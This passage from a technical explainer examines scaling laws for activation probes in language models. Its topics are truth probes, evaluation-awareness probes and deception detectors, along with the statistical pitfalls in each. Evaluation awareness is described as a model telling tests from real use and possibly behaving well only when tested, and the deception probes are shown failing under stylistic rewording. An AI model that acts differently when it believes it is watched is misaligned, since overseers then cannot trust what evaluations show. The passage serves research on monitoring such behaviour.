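The curve probably combines two effects. A larger model may store facts in a form that is easier for a probe to extract, and it also stores more of them. If a small model never learned where Bruce Darnell served, no probe can find the answer in its activations.

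### Where an accuracy bar puts the start of an ability

Suppose a researcher says that a model can judge truth if its probe reaches a certain AUROC. Solving the formula for N gives the size at which the error first falls to a chosen value E*:

N = (0.15 / E*)^(1/0.22).

| AUROC bar | Size at which the curve crosses it | Qwen2.5 models that pass, according to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.3 billion | all seven |
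| 0.85 | 1 billion | six, from 1.5B up |
| 0.90 | 6 billion | four, from 7B up |
| 0.95 | about 150 billion | none |

The ability seems to appear near 1 billion parameters with one bar and near 6 billion with another, although the curve has no jump. The crossing point moves this far because the curve is so shallow that halving the permitted error requires a model about 23 times as large. A small deviation from the curve can also change whether a model near the bar passes. The curve gives Qwen2.5-7B an error of 0.098, so a deviation of 0.012 could put it on either side of the 0.90 bar.

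As with the lie detectors, a probe can have a high AUROC but only a modest detection rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same normal approximation gives a detection rate of about 47% for an error (1 − AUROC) of 0.056 and 15% for an error of 0.18.

### The same number of labels for every model

With few labels, the error is close to 0.5, the value for guessing. As the number of labels D grows, it falls towards E(N):

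E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × D₀ / (D + D₀).

D₀ is the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway from 0.5 to its floor. Wu and Wei fitted it separately for each model and got 8,200 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 240 for Qwen2.5-72B.

With 1,000 labels each, the small model's error is 0.18 + 0.32 × 8,200/9,200 = 0.47, and the large model's is 0.056 + 0.444 × 240/1,240 = 0.14. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of labels, and its last row shows the measured errors.

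| Labels for each model | Error, 0.5B | Error, 72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Training both probes on the same number of labels can still bias the comparison. With 1,000 labels each, the difference between the models is more than twice as large as it is with a million. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 would conclude that the small model's activations contain almost no information about truth, when the probe only needed more examples. With 32 labels each, the comparison understates the difference because neither probe has learned much.

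Wu and Wei's final law replaces the separate half-way points with a single constant, D₀ = 3,400/√N. This is less accurate, with a typical deviation of 0.030 instead of 0.017 and a largest deviation of 0.115. It puts the half-way points at about 4,800 and 400, so the difference at 1,000 labels is 0.26, still about twice the difference at a million.

The number of labels also affects which kind of probe looks better. For the 7-billion-parameter model, CC++ has 28 times as many weights as a linear probe that reads only the last token at one layer. Using only the smaller Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei predicted that in the 32-billion-parameter model the linear probe would do better below 9,300 labels and CC++ would do better above that. The measured crossover was at 9,100 labels.

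### Different families, different slopes

The same form of law fitted the other four families on the truth task, but with different constants. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. At these rates, a tenfold increase in size would remove 60% of the error in Qwen3.5 but only 21% in Ministral 3. The OLMo-3 figure comes from just two models, which is too few to test whether the law fits that family.

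The constant in the label law ranged from 400 in Qwen3.5 to 3,400 in Qwen2.5. Using the same number of labels for every model can therefore distort comparisons between families as well as between sizes.

To test the laws, Wu and Wei fitted them to at least three of a family's smallest models and predicted the error of the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Extending a straight line through the two largest models in the fit gave a prediction within 0.02 in 54% of cases. The laws are accurate enough for planning how many labels to collect, but often not for deciding whether a model will pass a bar. If the predicted AUROC is 0.944, a margin of 0.02 spans 0.924 to 0.964, which includes values on both sides of a 0.95 bar.

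The fits also come from base models, while most deployed models have had further training. When Wu and Wei used the last-token probe on Qwen2.5, the instruction-tuned models had a lower error than the base models at every size. A curve fitted to the base models would therefore overestimate the error of the instruction-tuned models, even if the slope were similar.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

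A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could choose to behave well only during tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that this ability, called evaluation awareness, follows a power law in model size. They argued that the law could be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

At every layer, the probe's direction is the average activation for prompts that suggest a test minus the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use. The probes then scored 400 prompts from another dataset, and the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 was selected. A model's awareness score is the distance between that layer's AUROC and 0.5.

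The paper gives the number of models as 15 but names only ten besides the Qwen2.5 models, which its main analysis excludes: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS. Gemma 3 is the only one of these families with more than two sizes, and its largest model doesn't follow the family's trend. The Qwen models didn't show the expected rise with size either. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded them partly because of reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

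Keeping each model's best layer favours deeper models only slightly, because they have more layers to choose from. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a probe with no real signal has a standard deviation of about 0.029. Its largest distance from 0.5 would average about 0.06 over 20 independent layers and 0.08 over 80. Real layers aren't independent, so the difference would be smaller.

The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. The paper reports no results for shuffled labels or for a classifier that sees only the prompts' words, so part of the trend could come from larger models representing the wording or layout of prompts more clearly. When the researchers changed only the chat template around the prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's AUROC changed substantially. A rising power law also can't continue indefinitely, because AUROC's distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5.

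Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 11 models, with more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this question.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of the best layer (1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
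|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
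| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

AUROC rises and falls in Qwen2.5 and drops steadily in Gemma 2. An AUROC of 0.75 from this many prompts has a standard error of about 0.024, so the differences among the three largest Qwen models may be noise. The fall of 0.17 in Gemma 2 is much too large to be noise. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

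These results contradict a universal law, but they don't show that awareness falls with size in Gemma 2, because it is unclear how well AUROC measures awareness. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B have the highest AUROCs in their family, yet they did no better than guessing when asked. Answers are also an imperfect measure, because a model may have the information but fail to use it. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions.

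The best layer in Qwen2.5-14B raises another doubt because it was the first of 48, if the layers are numbered as Manek describes. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention module, so each first-layer vector would depend only on its own token. Averaging a score over these vectors would amount to a weighted count of words, and the probe could reach its AUROC of 0.754 without the model understanding the situation.

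Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested what probes for evaluation awareness respond to in Llama 3.1 8B. After another model rewrote ordinary chat prompts as benchmark questions, a probe trained on both types of prompt flagged 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. Rewriting the chat prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The probe also missed every test prompt written in a conversational style.

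When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it flagged all the conversational test prompts and only 7.2% of the rewritten chat prompts. The model may therefore represent the purpose of a prompt separately from its format. But the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. Devbunova tested only one model and used a different kind of probe from Chaudhary and colleagues, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of their trend came from format.

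### An inverse trend caused by narrow training data

In the comparison of lie detectors on 31 models, detection tended to improve with capability. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found what looked like the opposite in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. When the test data resembled the training data, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size, so the probes for all four models would meet any ordinary standard. Kumar then changed the style of the text in eight ways, including pirate speech, sarcasm and poetry. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, about chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

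To test whether the inverse trend arose because larger models hide deception better, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. AUROC was 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger one, and the trend disappeared. The larger model's activations had already contained the distinction between deception and honesty, but the original training data hadn't taught the probe to separate it from style.

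The repair covers only two sizes in one family. Kumar also produced the deceptive examples by instructing the models to lie, so the probes may detect the instruction. According to Kumar's own analysis, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly anyway.

Kumar also examined how many dimensions of the activations carry the distinction, using principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Probes limited to one component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, and probes with five had more than 0.90. Yet when compared with a permutation null, no dimensions were significant for any type of deception.

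These two findings are compatible because weak signals can add up. Suppose deceptive and honest examples differ by 0.8 standard deviations on each of five independent components. One component alone gives an AUROC of Φ(0.8/√2) = 0.71. Combining all five gives a separation of 0.8 × √5 = 1.79 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.90. Each component could fail a strict significance test on its own, while a probe that combines them works well. Finding no significant dimensions is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the information.

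### A strong signal in some architectures and a weak one in others

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, looked for a signal, beyond a model's own confidence, that the model is about to predict the next token badly. The score is the rank correlation between a probe's output and the prediction error at each token, after controlling for the model's highest output probability and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, this adjustment removed 44% to 76% of the original correlation, so unadjusted scores can't be compared safely.

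The adjusted score was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, although both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads and a width of 4,096. In the Llama family, the score fell from 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion. Size didn't explain the differences among the Pythia models, which had similar training recipes. The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.10, and the other six scored 0.21 to 0.38. In Pythia-1.4B, the signal was strong early in training and then faded, even as the model's predictions improved.

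Carmichael calls the signal collapsed when the score is about 0.15 or lower, and healthy when it is about 0.21 or higher. The 0.21 threshold comes from the weakest of the six better Pythia models, so it fits that family by construction. Gemma 3 4B scores 0.191, which is between the two thresholds.

Using a separate null for each model changes how weak scores are interpreted. In Pythia-1.4B, ten probes trained on shuffled labels had a mean score of −0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.036, and the real score of 0.106 was higher than all ten. Pythia-1.4B therefore probably has a weak signal, although ten shuffles are too few for significance at the 5% level. In GPT-2 the standard deviation was 0.019, so the same cut-off of 0.15 is 4 standard deviations above the null in Pythia-1.4B and 7 in GPT-2.

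Training a probe on too few labels can also make a model seem to lack the signal. Carmichael generally trained probes on 350 tokens for each dimension of the model's width, but Qwen2.5-0.5B needed between 450 and 600. With fewer, its score stayed near the lower cut-off and barely varied between training runs, so consistent scores did not show that the probe had enough tokens. The collapsed models stayed weak even with more tokens.

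### Flagging the same share of outputs in every model

To see whether the probes would be useful in practice, Carmichael flagged a fixed share of tokens in each model, such as the 20% with the highest probe scores. This sets a separate threshold for each model, so differences in the scale of the scores no longer matter. It also equalises the number of outputs someone has to check, which is sensible if checking capacity is limited.

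It doesn't equalise the error rates. If a share π of outputs are errors, then

flag rate = π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate.

Two detectors that both rank outputs perfectly can still get different results at the same flag rate if their models make errors at different rates. Suppose 5% of one model's outputs are errors and 40% of another's, and each detector flags the 20% of outputs it ranks as most likely to be errors. The first detector catches every error but also flags 16% of the correct outputs. The second flags no correct outputs but catches only half the errors.

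Carmichael removed this difference in one test by counting a token as an error if the model's prediction error on it was above that model's median, so half the tokens counted as errors in every model. The table shows the share of all errors that the probe flagged but the model's confidence did not, when both flagged the same number of tokens.

| Model | Adjusted score | Extra errors caught, 5% flagged | Extra errors caught, 20% flagged |
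|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.255 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.214 | 6.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 3.8% | 11.6% |

These figures need a baseline, because flagging tokens at random also catches errors that confidence misses. At a flag rate of 20%, random flags catch 20% of those missed errors. Half the tokens are errors and confidence flags only a fifth of all tokens, so it catches at most 40% of the errors and misses at least 60%. The missed errors that random flags catch are therefore at least 0.2 × 60% = 12% of all errors. Carmichael calculated a random baseline of 13.0% for GPT-2, only 1.9 points below the probe. The two Llama probes did no better than the 12% minimum.

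By the same reasoning, the random figure at a 5% flag rate is between 4.5% and 4.75%, provided that confidence does at least as well as guessing. Five of the six probes beat this, including the one for Llama 3.1 8B, whose signal counts as collapsed. The choice of flag rate therefore affects which models seem to have a useful probe, much as the AUROC threshold affected where the ability to judge truth seemed to begin.

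Carmichael also applied the probes to question answering in three instruction-tuned models. At a flag rate of 20%, they caught 10.9% to 13.4% of errors that confidence missed in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Carmichael didn't compute random baselines for these tasks. If confidence caught 40% of the errors, random flags would add 12%, so catching "about one in eight" extra errors isn't yet evidence that the probes help.
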